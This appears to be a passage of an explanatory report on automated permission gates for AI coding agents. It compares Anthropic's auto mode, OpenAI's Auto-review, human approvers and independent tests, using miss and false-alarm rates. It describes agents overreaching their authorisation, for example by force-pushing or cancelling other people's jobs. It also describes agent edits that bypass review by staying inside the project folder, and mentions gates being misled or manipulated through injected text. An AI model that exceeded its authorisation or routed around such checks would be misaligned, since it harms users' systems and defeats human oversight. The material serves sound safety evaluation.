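The 17% miss rate is a rough estimate because it comes from nine misses in 52 actions, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic also compared gate designs on this set, which may make the chosen design look slightly better than it is.

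In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the gate detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, it sometimes treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the gate's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

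When the gate blocks an action, the agent tries again, much as the Road Runner agent had to choose again. The coding agent receives the reason for the block and an instruction to find a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system escalates to the user.

### Withholding information from the gate

The gate in auto mode receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they might lead the gate to classify a bad action as safe. It also removes tool results, such as file contents and web pages, because a web page might contain text designed to manipulate any model that reads it.

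This protection also removes evidence that the gate sometimes needs. If an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the gate can't determine whether the agent found it in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. Anthropic compared its design with two others. A gate that also received the explanations and tool results did worse on overreaching actions, perhaps because the agent's framing influenced it or the longer record was harder to read. A gate that received only the commands had the fewest misses, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

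Anthropic has since added some information back. By August, the gate could check whether code was going to a public or private destination, and it received a list of what had changed before a command that might discard unsaved work. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the gate now also receives the project's file of standing instructions and any notes from users' own scripts that are attached to a tool result. The company still removes the tool results from the requests that Claude Code sends to the gate.

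### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released Auto-review for its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. Codex normally works in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. The gate reviews only actions that need to go beyond those limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from the company's internal use. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them. The gate approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After those refusals, the agent found a safer way four times and asked the user three times. Under manual approval, the user would have had to answer 720 prompts.

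In a separate sample of requests that users had already approved, the gate approved 99.1%. This figure measures agreement with users rather than accuracy. The other 0.9% would all be false alarms if the users were always right, but Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that users sometimes approve commands they don't fully understand, so some of those refusals may have been correct.

The gate stopped 90.3% of the overreaching actions in the test and missed 9.7%. The test cases were artificial because real work at OpenAI contained too few dangerous actions. The result is hard to compare with Anthropic's 17%, which came from different cases.

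The two companies also chose different inputs for their gates. OpenAI's *Auto-review* states that the gate typically receives relevant tool results and the messages the agent shows the user, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. The gate can also look up missing facts without changing anything. Outside testers and the companies' own staff have misled both gates into approving harmful actions, and neither company claims that its gate guarantees safety.

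### The study of 1,053 testers

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic compared it with human approvers. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

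The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), while the gate stopped 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that the gate alone stopped 800 and the testers alone stopped six. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Person stopped it | Person approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate stopped it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Gate allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
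| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Together, the gate and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. Asking people to check everything the gate allowed would have stopped only six of the 116 commands it missed. That is 5%, compared with 15% of the commands the gate caught. If people's errors had been unrelated to the gate's, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116. The commands the gate missed were apparently harder for people too, although a few difficult commands could account for the difference if the vendor used them in many sessions.

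The testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the gate's rate stayed the same. Even early on, they approved more than four in five, so fatigue during the session can't be the main explanation. They may already have had a habit of clicking "approve", or they may not have understood the commands.

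The result is discouraging for gates that copy human supervisors, because a perfect copy of these testers would have missed 86% of the dangerous commands.

The gap between 13.6% and 89% is far too large to be chance, but it doesn't show that the gate is better than human review in general. Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted the files. The published results also omit false alarm rates for this test, and a gate that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Above all, the study measured habitual clicking rather than careful review. Anthropic had written in March that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for users who check every action carefully.

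Anthropic's second comparison used real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. In a blog post about the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agreed that auto mode was better than constant prompts, but he noted that it still missed 11% of the planted commands and called for more independent confirmation of the company's security claims.

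People did much better in another experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 everyday actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of the actions went beyond the task. People who approved each action separately stopped about 60% of the overreaching actions, letting through 96 of 238. A design with automated review stopped about 54%, but the difference could easily be due to chance. With only 18 prompts, participants had less time to grow tired, and more than a third of the prompts contained a bad action, instead of one per session.

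### Why an independent test found 81% misses

Ji, Li and colleagues published the first independent evaluation of auto mode, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, in April 2026. They wrote 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812", and an answer key listing which jobs, files or services the agent was allowed to change. The agent attempted 253 changes. Auto mode let through 115 (81%) of the 142 changes that went beyond the answer key and blocked 22 (20%) of the 111 that stayed within it.

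The miss rate was high partly because the dangers were much less obvious than in Anthropic's tests. Those tests used planted commands that were clearly dangerous and 52 real examples that were all bad enough for someone to notice. In the independent test, a permitted job and a forbidden one could have nearly identical names, so the command to cancel either looked equally routine. Ji and colleagues write that their result does not contradict the 17%, because the two tests used very different situations.

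Another reason is that many actions never reached the gate. The simulated systems' job lists and stored files were inside the project folder, where auto mode allows edits without review. When the agent couldn't find the proper command, it sometimes edited the list directly. These edits made up 93 of the 253 changes, and 51 of the 93 were forbidden. Of the 160 changes the gate reviewed, it missed 64 of the 91 forbidden ones (70%) and blocked 22 of the 69 permitted ones (32%).

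The answer key also contained rules that the gate never received. In a quarter of the requests, the user asked about "the stale jobs" instead of "my stale jobs", but the key still forbade changes to other people's jobs. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reran the requests in November with newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and a third agent, Qwen Code. Of the 143 forbidden actions the agents proposed, 132 broke only rules that did not appear in the request or any tool result. A human approver with the same information would have had to guess those rules or ask about them.

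Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request to state the limits, for example that the agent could delete only files belonging to a certain person and project. They reran the gates on the same recorded actions.

| Gate | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
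| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Misses and false alarms both fell, which a stricter threshold could not have achieved. The figures for Claude Code are rough because they rest on 24 forbidden actions. Yang and colleagues submitted those actions with the original requests three times, and the gate missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. The added sentences also came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, which users' own instructions often won't be.

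Stating the limits helped the agents as well. When all three agents repeated the full set of tasks with the extra sentence, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs, so the gate had none to detect.

Some misses remained even when the gate had detected the problem. In one run with the limits stated, the Codex gate rated 76 of the 84 forbidden actions as poorly authorised. It blocked all 46 of these that it also rated high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium-risk, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible. Anthropic's gate had made a similar mistake when it identified a danger but still allowed the action.

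### When more information helps the gate

Yang and colleagues also tested ten model settings on the same actions with and without tool results. With the original requests, adding tool results changed the average miss rate from 58% to 62%. With the limits stated, adding them reduced it from 9% to 2%. The effect was greatest when a command cancelled a job identified only by number. The gate then needed the earlier list of jobs to find out who owned the job, and the miss rate fell from 60% to 4%.

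This may help explain why Anthropic saw no benefit from a fuller record. Information about who owns a job is useful only if the gate also treats ownership as relevant. One of Anthropic's main reasons for removing tool results was to prevent manipulation of the gate through its input, but the experiment included no manipulation attempts, so it measures the restriction's drawbacks without measuring the protection it provides.

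Any gate is limited by the information it receives. Some dangers don't appear in the conversation because a command's effect depends on files that the gate hasn't received. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears out old build files and recompiles a program. In one project it deletes only temporary files, but in another, with different build instructions, it deletes the source code.

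The Caper system first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace. It records which files changed, which protected files the command read and whether the command tried to use the network. A language model then receives a short report of these effects and decides whether they fit the user's request. If the model refuses the command, Caper restores the earlier state.

Wu, Chen and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file. Harm occurred in 7.8% of these tasks with Caper, compared with at least 35.3% with six existing systems, including auto mode. Caper blocked only 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. The researchers built the system and this set of tasks, but harm was also least common with Caper on a set built by others, at 6.7% compared with at least 14.8%. The method works only for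 effects that the computer can undo. A sent email can't be recalled, so Caper cuts off outside network access while it tests a command.

### What a test with careful experts would show

The most important comparison for dangerous work is between the gate and an expert who is rested and paying attention, and neither the 13.6% nor the 81% measures it. Researchers could test this by having the gate and experienced developers judge the same commands. The developers would review commands on copies of their own projects, in short sessions, with time to open the relevant files. The set would need to include safe commands, so that the researchers could count false alarms, as well as both obvious dangers and subtle ones like those in the independent test.

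If the experts stopped 95% of the obviously dangerous commands, the 13.6% would reflect inattention or inexperience, and careful review would be better than the gate for important decisions. If they stopped only 40%, even careful readers would be failing to understand the commands, and showing reviewers each command's effects would probably help more than giving them rest.

The number of the gate's misses that experts catch would matter as much as the total each catches. The paid testers caught six of the 116 commands that the gate missed. If experts caught half of them, the gate and the experts together would stop 995 of the 1,053 commands, or 94.5%, compared with 89% for the gate alone. On ambiguous requests, researchers could also compare people reviewing their own projects with equally careful people reviewing a stranger's. If the owners did much better, that would show that their advantage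 comes from knowing what the agent may change, which they could tell the gate in a written sentence.

Even a good result for the experts would apply only while they stayed rested. In OpenAI's example, asking a person to check every action the gate approved would mean 713 prompts per 10,000 actions, enough to tire reviewers again. Anthropic recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, which would mean fewer prompts, but its study did not test how many dangerous commands people catch under those conditions.
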